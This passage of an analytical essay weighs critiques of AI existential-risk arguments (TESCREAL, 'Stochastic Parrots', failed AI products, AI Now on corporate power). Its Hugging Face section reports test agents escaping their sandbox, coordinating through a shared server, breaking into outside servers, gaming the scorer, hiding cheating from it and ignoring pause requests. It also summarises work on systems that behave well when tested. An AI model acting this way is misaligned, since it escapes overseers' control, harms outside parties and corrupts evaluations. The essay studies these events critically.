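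### One ideology or several

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan found the concept useful up to a point. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths. But they share assumptions that most people would find odd, such as that the future is about to become very strange and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be the first thing a medieval peasant noticed.

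But nobody would infer from this that Republicans hold Democratic views, and Brennan accuses Torres of making roughly that mistake with the bundle. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this, saying that many people working on AGI do not hold these beliefs but that the ideologies drive the race anyway. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, still calls the seven ideologies a single "movement" that dates from the early 1990s, so Brennan's distinction does not seem to have changed the thesis.

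Brennan also thinks the quarrel over longtermism is really about facts. People who believe AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry about AI, and others will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about future generations.

That holds only for some probabilities. At Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, with 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 400 million living people, and no one needs a theory about the far future to care about that. At one in a billion, the expected loss is eight people, so extinction would be a minor concern unless future people count. Longtermists do count them, and Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people, which makes the expected loss 10⁴⁹ even at one in a billion. Torres is right to find this kind of calculation alarming, since it could justify almost any sacrifice now on the basis of almost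 any probability, however small. Brennan's answer is that people who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous systems soon and don't rely on tiny probabilities. The published estimates support this, although it is harder to know what the donors think.

### When a belief's origin is evidence against it

On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the paper, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the push to build AGI to eugenics. They use this history to question the goal of building AGI. A goal cannot be false, but its history can show that it serves values most people reject, which is a fair reason to ask whether society should pursue it. Almost everyone who fears extinction from AI would be glad if society decided not to build AGI.

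The existential-risk argument consists mostly of predictions, and only its first premise, that people will build very capable systems, depends much on what anyone wants. The history strengthens the argument on that point, because founders who see superintelligence as humanity's destiny are more likely to keep building it when the profits disappoint or the tests look bad. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on the TESCREAL paper, similarly observes that the threat of an apocalypse has not stopped members of the bundle from developing AGI, and instead drives them to get there first. That is a reason to expect the careless competition that the fourth premise relies on.

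Critics could still use the origins objection against the belief that AI is dangerous. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes critics who think the influence of these ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual standing of research on aligning AI with human goals. Some of them argue that extinction is the only AI harm that frightens rich people, because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everybody else does first.

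This may well explain why rich people find extinction so interesting, but their interest has no effect on how likely it is. Suppose a woman gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that people could lose control of advanced AI, then learns that nearly everyone on a transhumanist mailing list believes it. If they would have believed it whatever the evidence, their agreement is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 10 per cent rather than drop to 5. When the origins objection succeeds, it removes their agreement as a reason to believe the claim, but it gives her no reason to think the claim is false.

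Next she learns that a pioneer of neural networks, with no ties to those movements, has come to share the worry late in his career. She puts the chance of this at 40 per cent if the danger is real and 10 per cent if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31 per cent.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are real examples. Both spent decades building the technology and became publicly alarmed around 2023, when they saw what large language models could do. They don't count as two separate witnesses, because they have been colleagues for years and had by then heard the same arguments, some of them from people in the bundle. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, remained unconvinced. The woman puts the chance that he would stay unconvinced at 60 per cent if the danger were real and 90 per cent if it were not, which moves her odds to 8:27, a probability of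 about 23 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how little the ideology matters once there are witnesses from outside it.

The worry is also older than the movements. The statistician I. J. Good, who came after Turing and Wiener, published his speculations on an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1966, 22 years before the Extropy Institute existed.

Eugenics also gave rise to statistical methods that are far more widely used than AGI. An older version of the further-reading page for DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* includes Aubrey Clayton's article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton devised regression and correlation, and his follower Karl Pearson developed them. A researcher who tests whether a bank's credit software rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group will very probably run a regression. The soundness of her result depends on her data, not on Galton's reasons for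 devising the method.

Ancestry is a better guide to where the mistakes might be. Eugenicists believed that intelligence is a single quantity that some people have more of, and talk of "superintelligence" often repeats this idea. But the existential-risk argument doesn't depend on it. The systems Carlsmith describes need only a few abilities that confer power, whether or not those abilities have a common factor.

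The same rules apply to critics. Torres worked in longtermism before leaving it, and DAIR depends on foundations that want to challenge Silicon Valley's account of AI, but neither fact makes any of the dates in the TESCREAL paper wrong.

### A system with no defined task

The paper's other argument comes from engineering and doesn't depend on Galton. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It tests the software on 3,000 X-rays from infected patients like its own, and the software finds every case. Software that missed one case in 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the hospital can be fairly confident that the true miss rate is lower. The inference works because the X-rays in the test resemble the ones the software will be used on later.

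In one morning, a hospital's general assistant might be asked for a drug dose by a nurse, for a redundancy letter by a manager, and for advice on contesting a will by a patient's son. No fixed set of test questions can represent everything it might be asked. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design tests to establish what such a system should and should not be used for. Because AGI is supposed to do anything, they consider it inherently unsafe. They recommend "well-scoped" tools built for a stated job, such as recognising a crop disease or translating one language.

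They have a good example in Galactica, a model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because it had given users authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism.

Some definitions of AGI are more vulnerable to this argument than others. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook describes an algorithm for acting "in any environment", and no test could cover every environment. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That covers an enormous number of jobs, but they can be listed, so a regulator could in principle test the system as a bookkeeper and then as a radiographer, and license it for one job at a time.

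Developers can also test for particular dangers without testing every use. The virology test mentioned earlier, for example, measures a model's skill at troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which can be done without defining what the model is for. However, passing tests for known dangers provides no information about dangers that nobody has tested for.

A technology may be safe even if nobody can show that it is. A wild mushroom that nobody can identify may be good to eat, but it would still be wrong to serve it to 300 wedding guests. For a technology that millions of people use, Gebru and Torres's argument probably needs only the claim that nobody can show it is safe.

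Their engineering argument supports two premises of the existential-risk argument. If nobody can specify what a system should do in every situation, developers will struggle to give it the goals they intend (the second premise). If nobody can test it properly, they may fail to notice a problem in time (the fourth). The argument does not bear on whether a badly specified system would seek power or whether the result could be extinction. Gebru and Torres have in mind nonsense about crushed glass, and a man in Belgium who reportedly killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him, but their reasoning is not limited to harms on that scale. If tests cannot rule out bad medical advice, they cannot rule out something much worse either, unless there is an independent reason to think the system could never be capable of it.

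Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell reached a similar conclusion in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in the same month, April 2024. The paper concerns systems that make long-term plans much better than people do. If such a system is pursuing a reward that people can withhold, it has a reason to stop them from withholding it. Testing whether it would do so is dangerous if the test gives it a real chance to succeed. Without that chance, the test is uninformative, because a capable system may recognise it and behave well. Cohen and his colleagues therefore proposed that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable systems of this type.

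Gebru and Torres argue that a good test result would not carry over to real use, because nobody knows what people will ask and so the test questions are unrepresentative. Cohen and his co-authors reach the same conclusion because the system may act differently when it matters than it did in the test.

Giving a system a defined task solves the first problem but not the second. The investment system in the first section had a clear job, and that job gave it a reason to resist being switched off. To avoid this, a "well-scoped" system would also need limits on what it can do and how far ahead it plans. The tools Gebru and Torres recommend happen to meet this stricter standard, since software for recognising crop disease doesn't plan anything. Their remedy is therefore better than their argument for it, and it would satisfy many people who fear extinction.

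The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 illustrate the second problem more than the first. The agents were taking tests with a set purpose, and the testing itself harmed outside organisations.

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a related recommendation without relying on the TESCREAL paper's historical account of eugenics. It calls on researchers to set specific engineering and social goals, accept that several approaches may be worthwhile, and bring more disciplines and communities into the work. Readers who find the TESCREAL paper's history unconvincing can still accept this advice.

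### The paper's claims sorted

Jaiswal's summary contains eight main claims, four about the bundle and four about the race to build AGI.

| Claim in the TESCREAL paper | Kind of reply | Bearing on the five premises |
|---|---|---|
| The ideologies share eugenicist ancestors and many members | Origins | None |
| They promise both paradise and apocalypse, as religions do | Origins | None |
| Prejudices from the first wave of eugenics survive among them | Origins | None |
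| Their wealthy followers finance the race to AGI | Political | Supports the first |
| Nobody can test a system that has no defined task | Technical premise | Supports the second and fourth |
| Large models consume resources and use data that nobody has checked | Priority | None |
| Describing AI as human-like lets companies escape blame | Political | None |
| Talk of existential safety hides harms already happening | Political, with the distraction claim | None |

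The last claim is somewhat persuasive when applied to companies. Globaia points out that Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and founded the AI company xAI three months later.

This argument works less well against people who want everyone to stop. DAIR's further reading includes a Politico report on a cryptocurrency investor's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. The gift is larger than what Humanity AI has promised over five years, and on Gebru and Torres's account it is money from the TESCREAL bundle. But the institute is behind the pause letter, and it is hard to see how paying people to campaign against the AI race finances the race. Torres also supports a moratorium, possibly a permanent one, according to Brennan, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on what should happen next than either is to OpenAI.

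Solid reporting supports the sixth claim. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The operators of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training image generators, took it down in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. A start-up that translates Ethiopian languages lost investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although those companies' models did poorly in those languages. These cases justify laws on labour and data regardless of how likely AI is to cause extinction.

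*Whose Safety?* makes a point not covered in the table. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it challenges the "humanity" that the bundle promises to liberate, because this idea of the human excludes Black and marginalised people. This is a problem for the fifth premise, since "humanity's permanent loss of control" suggests that humanity has control now, and many people have never had any say over the armies, banks and governments that rule their lives. For them, a world run by machines might differ less from the present than it would for a senator. The point doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill them too.

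### The reply to the pause letter

Gebru had made many of these objections a year before the TESCREAL paper. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter's first reference, cited for the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks, was the paper usually known as "Stochastic Parrots", which was published in 2021 and was at the centre of Gebru's departure from Google.

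Four of that paper's authors objected before the end of the month: Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru. They were understandably annoyed, because they had warned that people mistake fluent text for understanding, and the letter used their work to support a claim about machines that rival human intelligence.

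The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic images and text. In much of the rest of their statement, they objected to the letter's priorities, saying it ignored harms that were already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers and taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called for rules that make companies disclose their training data and prove that their products are safe. These rules would also help anyone worried about losing control of AI, because an inspector who doesn't know how a company trained a system would have trouble finding unintended goals in it.

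They also attributed the fear of powerful digital minds to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. This is the simplest form of origins objection, and the test above applies to it. Bengio signed the letter, though he was not a longtermist.

The four did dispute one technical premise, the first, by describing the digital minds as imaginary. If they are right, most of the argument fails. They gave little support for this claim in the statement itself, which relies on their earlier work on language models.

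They added that the race consists of decisions companies make for profit, so nobody has to accept it as inevitable and merely adapt. People who signed the letter could agree with this and with MacArthur's claim that Silicon Valley's vision is not inevitable.

### Bender and Hanna

Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research, then wrote the Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). The real harms they cite include wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse company laboratories of using unscientific reports about existential risk to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

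The word "over" in the title makes this an objection about priorities, which presupposes that regulators have to choose. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has made the same assumption from the other side. Asked about present-day harms such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, these other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't show that regulators have to choose. A man with a small chance of a heart attack this year still needs his broken arm set, even though the arm won't matter if he dies.

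The essay's case is much stronger if the word "imaginary" is right, because an imaginary risk deserves none of a regulator's time. Bender and Hanna devoted far more space to that claim in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They mainly argue that "AI" is largely a sales term for various kinds of automation, and that the companies' promises depend on people believing that the machines think or soon will. They treat predictions of doom and predictions of abundance as two versions of the same sales pitch, much as Torres's Truthdig essay *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces "boosters and doomers" to common origins.

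Here the critics do dispute the first premise. The thesis implies limits on what the systems will be able to do, so it can be tested against what they achieve. Industry hype doesn't show whether the thesis is true, because many heavily promoted products have worked.

Refuting the first premise would not remove every danger in the argument. The council software that wrongly cut off 900 families did not think, but the families still lost their money. Bender and Hanna write about this kind of harm. A government that let unreliable software run its power grid and weapons could cause a catastrophe without any system seeking power, and people could still misuse AI. If the thesis is correct, it refutes only the fear that a system will outwit the people who try to correct it.

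## The claim that AI systems do not work as described

Well before Bender wrote *The AI Con*, she, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that language models produce fluent text with no meaning behind it. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) claimed in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that many AI products already on the market do not work. Both claims bear on the first premise of the existential-risk argument, which concerns how capable AI systems will become. Neither paper was written as a reply to that argument. Raji and colleagues gave it one paragraph, and Bender and colleagues did not discuss it.

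The two papers make the critics' most technical case, and neither acknowledges money from Ford, MacArthur or Omidyar Network. The acknowledgements in "Stochastic Parrots" name no funder. According to them, an employer made some of the seven authors take their names off the paper. Mitchell appears in the byline as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Gebru's institute got its first grants only later that year. Raji and colleagues thank the Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. The League is a non-profit, so other donors' money may have passed through it, but the acknowledgement doesn't mention any.

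### Predicting the next word

A language model is a system trained to predict text. For decades, people used language models to choose between candidate sentences. A dictation program, for example, used one to pick the likelier sentence when a word sounded like both "flour" and "flower." Newer models generate text. In slides for a medical lecture, Bender described this as a change from asking which string is more plausible to asking what word comes next.

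Given the words "The nurse took the patient's", a model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 45 per cent to "temperature", 20 per cent to "pulse" and almost nothing to "trombone". The program draws a word at random according to those odds, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which is called "stochastic" because it is governed by chance. The odds come from patterns in the training text, and Bender and colleagues argue that nothing in the procedure refers to an actual nurse.

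"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not deny that language models produce text that looks good. It argues that a model joins word forms according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning", and that readers supply the meaning themselves because they automatically imagine a writer with something to say, even when there is none.

Bender and colleagues also had experimental evidence. Models had posted record scores on tests of language understanding, but when researchers removed accidental clues from the questions, they found that the models had been relying on them. If the right answer to a quiz contains the word "not" more often than the wrong answers do, a system can score well by looking for "not". A high score is then weak evidence of understanding, and Bender and colleagues worried that the field was putting its effort into beating tests that did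 not measure what people thought they did.

### The octopus on the cable

The theoretical case came from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding (NLU) that Bender wrote with Alexander Koller, another computational linguist. Weil, who profiled Bender for New York magazine, called it "the octopus paper" after its main thought experiment.

Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at spotting statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how the second islander will answer the first. Then it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the first islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply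 with the kind of praise that earlier inventions got, without knowing what a coconut is. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside language, including what speakers are trying to do. In her slides, Bender makes a similar point about babies, who do not learn a language from television or radio alone but need someone to interact with.

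The story is persuasive partly because the octopus has overheard only two people. GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020, learned from at least 570 gigabytes of text, which very probably included advice on bears. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the bear stands for any situation nobody has written about. But then the question is how far patterns in existing text apply to new cases, which only testing can answer.

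The conclusion also applies only to systems that learn from text alone, which are fewer than people often assume. The octopus could learn quite a lot about sticks if it could suggest a spear, find out whether the spear held together, and suggest another. Developers now train models in roughly this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software package and earned a reward if its version passed. Such a reward gives the model some information about whether its output works, which text alone does not.

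Even if Bender and Koller are right about every model ever built, their argument counts against the first premise only if a lack of meaning limits what systems can do. A chess program can beat every human player without knowing what a king is. "Stochastic Parrots" comes closest to claiming such a limit where it restricts the models' success to tasks that can be done by manipulating form. It does not specify those tasks, and it did not forecast that progress would stop. Bender and colleagues expected models to keep growing for as long as size improved performance.

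The dangers listed in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" show how much harm text can do even if the system that produced it understands nothing, because readers supply the meaning. The paper cites an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, a technique that could fill a recruiting site with apparent sympathisers. It also describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

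### 283 failures

Raji and colleagues asked whether AI products do the job they are sold for. They started with a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalists and others, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They sorted these failures into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
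|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction | Software that claims to detect criminality in a face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design, build or safeguard the product badly | Idaho's formula for disability support, for which the state had thrown out two thirds of its records |
| Post-deployment failures | Real use differs from what the designers planned for | Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
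| Communication failures | Sellers overstate what the product does | ScaleFactor's "AI" book-keeping, which human accountants mostly did by hand |

In Michigan, a system called MIDAS wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

After the BBC found organised cheating on the English tests that foreign students took in Britain, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office, which had nobody able to check these results, began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate later ranged from 1 to 30 per cent, which would mean that between about 340 and 10,000 of the roughly 33,900 "invalid" results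 were wrong.

Raji and colleagues wanted regulators to notice that cases like these are easy to judge. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and ordinary law on misleading claims and defective goods may already apply. The researchers complained that critics of AI often miss this because they believe the advertising. A campaigner who warns that an algorithm can control how people vote has accepted the seller's account of the algorithm and differs only in thinking it is bad. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype".

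Raji and colleagues saw fears of uncontrollable AI as an example of the same mistake, since these fears assume that AI works. They called them "extremely premature" and thought it uncontroversial that nothing of the kind was close. The works they cited for this include a 2016 newspaper article and a 2018 paper, which are old sources for such a fast-moving field. They also argued that worrying about badly chosen goals presumes that the industry can make AI carry out any clearly stated objective, so that the only remaining difficulty is choosing a good one.

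### Failing at a task and lacking the ability

The 283 cases cannot show how often AI products fail, because Raji and colleagues selected them for having failed. The selection suits their purpose of mapping the kinds of failure, but it gives no basis for predicting what the next system will be able to do.

The products are also a poor guide to frontier research. Idaho's formula predicted people's support needs from old records, and many of the "AI" systems that public agencies use are simple hand-written rules. The failure of a spreadsheet-like formula in 2011 is weak evidence about a system that writes software in 2026. It is better evidence about the people who buy such systems and how readily officials accept output they can't check.

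Some tasks would remain impossible even for more capable AI systems. No system will predict crime accurately from police records that mostly show where the police went. But the tasks that matter most to the existential-risk argument, such as writing software or breaking into computers, are different because the computer shows at once whether an attempt succeeded.

Raji and colleagues' account of the worry about control is also out of date in one respect, and was arguably wrong when they wrote it. Some of the worry concerns badly chosen goals, like King Midas's, but the agent in the coin experiment went wrong even with a sound training signal. The second premise describes an industry that cannot get its systems to do what it asks, so evidence of such an industry supports the argument more than it weakens it.

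Raji and colleagues' remark that AI must "work at all" before it can be dangerous conflates two ideas. A product "works" in their sense when it does what its users need. A system is capable when it can do difficult things, whether or not anyone wanted them done. A removal man who steals a family's furniture has failed at the job they gave him, but he is still able to move furniture. Most of the 283 failures involved products that lacked both qualities. The existential-risk argument is about capable systems that don't do what their users need.

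Whether unreliability makes a capable system safer depends on the consequences of its mistakes. If a single mistake exposes the plan, a 50-step plan with a 95 per cent chance of success at each step works about 8 per cent of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08), so an unreliable system would be bad at that kind of plan. But if nobody is watching and failure has no consequences, a system that opens only 2 per cent of the locks it tries has a 98 per cent chance of opening at least one of 200 separate locks (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98).

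Failure also adds to the danger when people rely on the system. A hospital alarm that misses one emergency in 20 may be worse than no alarm if the nurses have stopped checking on patients. The same goes for software that developers use to monitor other AI systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and act on the results) has to exploit a weakness in a practice program and retrieve a string of characters called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sealed-off virtual computer. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do.

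The isolation failed. Some of the exercises were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages on a server that supplied software to all of them, and they used the same server to reach the internet. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

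According to OpenAI, the agents found login details that users had left exposed on the internet, used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and ran their own commands on dozens of its servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own test on 20 July.

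METR's investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that the agents' most common aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), had described them as searching Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Within four hours the agents had a method for producing the flag for any exercise. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would reject a flag they got by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this. OpenAI said that all the work on Hugging Face brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

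This is hard to dismiss as evidence of capability, whether or not any of the systems understood words like "server". People built them by training models to predict text and then rewarding success at tasks. The systems found unknown flaws in a real company's software, combined them into a working attack and kept at it for days. Some agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

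A defender of "Stochastic Parrots" could fairly object to some of the evidence about motives. The investigators inferred the agents' aims from text the agents generated, and Bender's main warning was that people read intentions into generated text. The objection has some force against a phrase like "the agents believed", but it does not change the fact that the servers ran the agents' commands.

The incident doesn't show that these systems are better than people at most consequential tasks, or even at this one, since no team of human experts attempted it. Hundreds of agents working in parallel had an advantage that no single expert has. They were also clumsy, getting in one another's way, ignoring requests to pause, and basing the whole attack on a wrong guess about the scorer. An internal research model that OpenAI had not released did most of the work. *Brief independent investigation of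 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence about control is mixed. It supports the fourth premise, that people notice problems too late. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such missed signals. Yet once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the runs and locked the model away, restoring control after a lapse of days.

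On the third premise, about gaining resources and resisting correction, the agents did collect passwords and access that went beyond their own exercises. OpenAI's reviewers found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked to increase what the group could do. But some agents also ended their own runs on purpose, to trigger a signal that would show the others how the scorer behaved. A drive to survive would not produce that, though a system might well do it if its own survival were useless to its goal. Greenblatt adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to hide their cheating from the scorer.

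The investigation had limits too. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed questions that METR thinks a fuller investigation of such incidents should answer, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. OpenAI tentatively concluded that training had rewarded some of the agents' more elaborate cheating.

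Raji and colleagues' table fits the incident surprisingly well. OpenAI had set its agents impossible tasks and left out a safety feature, a way for an agent to give up. The agents used the software server in a way its designers had not planned for. By the standards of 2022 this was a product failure like those in Idaho and Las Vegas, except that the agents not only failed at their tasks but also did something much more alarming that OpenAI had not asked for.

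### Where the capability question stands

In 2021, Bender and colleagues used GPT-3's answers to three questions about a Russian mercenary group as an example of impressive output. The answers were fluent, and the question was whether the model understood them. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had between them solved 700 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises at least once. Some of the other 198 cannot be solved.

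That figure needs the caution that "Stochastic Parrots" recommends. One correct answer from one model doesn't establish reliable performance. A flag also doesn't prove that the agent broke in as intended, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. The quiz with the word "not" in it had the same kind of problem, and Bender and colleagues deserve credit for warning the field about tests that systems can pass by the wrong route. The wrong routes have since become harder. Exploiting a clue such as the word "not" took no skill, whereas in 2026 agents worked out how the test generated its flags.

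AI systems also remain unreliable. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as "often-unreliable". To study what similar systems had done to Hugging Face, the investigators therefore depended on the kind of unreliable system that Raji and colleagues described.

The first premise, as a claim about most consequential tasks, remains a forecast. Carlsmith's narrower version is easier to meet. The virology result mentioned earlier does not meet it, but the idea is no longer fanciful. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could reasonably say that loss of control was a long way off, but that claim would be much harder to defend today. OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot", and one of the investigators, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last one. Both are judgements about the future. OpenAI also has a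 record of advertising its products' power, though reporting its own security failures would be an odd way to do that.

It would be unfair to say that everyone in this section denies AI's capabilities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, regard the label "AI capability deniers" for ethics researchers as an oversimplification. The label doesn't fit Raji and colleagues, who criticised IBM's sales campaign for Watson but allowed that the system may have been fully capable of particular useful tasks.

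Bender comes closer to fitting the label and has stood by her position. In 2025 she defended it in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author on a 2023 paper claiming to see "sparks" of AGI in language models. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes the debate. In her medical slides, she writes that generative AI is "Not 'AI', and definitely not 'AGI'", but she also sets out criteria for when doctors might properly use machine-written text, which suggests she does not think it useless. Her central claim is about meaning, so no test score or break-in can refute it, and it gives little guidance on what systems will be able to do next year.

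One sympathetic critic, who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, has moved further. In 2026 he said he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, and spoke instead of "stochastic flocks". His example was a diagram of how the agents in Anthropic's coding tool fit together. The new phrase keeps the claim about probability but drops the image of a single bird repeating what it has heard, the part that fits the events of July least well.

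## The AI Now Institute: corporate power and safety engineering

Staff at the AI Now Institute, which has had foundation money since 2017, ask who owns language models and seldom argue about whether the models understand words. Their main claim is that AI concentrates power in the few companies that already control the data, the computers and the customers. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes this case at length. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run the institute together, and Kate Brennan is one of its senior staff.

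### Who gains from talk of AGI

*The AGI Mythology*, the part of the AI Now Institute's report that deals with existential risk, describes how the promise of future AGI gives companies power now. Companies tell investors that AGI is close and propose to reach it by training ever larger models on ever more computing power. Only a handful of firms can afford this, so the money goes to those that are already the largest. Officials hear that a rival will build AGI if they hold their own companies back, so they support those companies and put off regulating them.

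The promise of AGI also changes whose advice counts. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt has dismissed the climate harm from data centres because he thinks people will never coordinate to solve climate change and AGI might solve it for them. Nurses have asked for years for a say in how hospitals use AI, but their complaints about current software look trivial if AGI is about to transform medicine.

Brennan and her colleagues think that warnings of extinction help the companies in much the same way. These warnings make flawed systems seem all-powerful and therefore desirable, and they support the idea that America must keep dangerous tools out of China's hands. They also reduce the debate to whether AI development should speed up or slow down, leaving out questions such as who should own AI.

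The evidence about AGI is good. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as AI that can make $100 billion in profits, which makes sense for an investor but is a strange way to define intelligence. There is also a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a programme that promised general advances in AI, partly out of fear that Japan would make them first. The programme failed to meet its own goals.

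The evidence about existential risk is much thinner. Brennan and her colleagues write that the people most vocal about the danger have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, but they cite only an article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google. Hinton did speed up the industry, but as an inventor, long before he began to warn about the danger. They offer no sales figures or survey of buyers to show that fear makes people adopt AI. They do have some evidence for the arms race in American export controls, though officials also had ordinary military reasons for those.

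Kak's own remarks in September 2026 count against the idea that talk of catastrophe narrows the debate. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of a Guardian article, she said the whirlwind of news about AI safety had opened "a policy window". That news included the break-in at Hugging Face as well as predictions of extinction, so the predictions were not the only cause.

AI Now cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This finding challenges companies that say more computing power will be enough. It is a weaker challenge to the first premise of the existential-risk argument, because developers could reach AGI by another route and because Carlsmith's narrower version requires less than AGI.

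Other writers have made the political objection in stronger and weaker forms. *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper from December 2025, argues that the existential-risk thesis "functions primarily as an ideological distraction" from concentrated computing power. It draws on Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the messaging service Signal. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the people sounding the alarm mostly meant well. In his view, they wanted to slow AI down, but by insisting that it would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and made the American government want the technology.

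### Whether interest produced the warnings

A roofer who says a roof needs replacing stands to earn £9,000 from the job. That is a good reason for the householder to get a second opinion, but not to conclude that the roof is sound.

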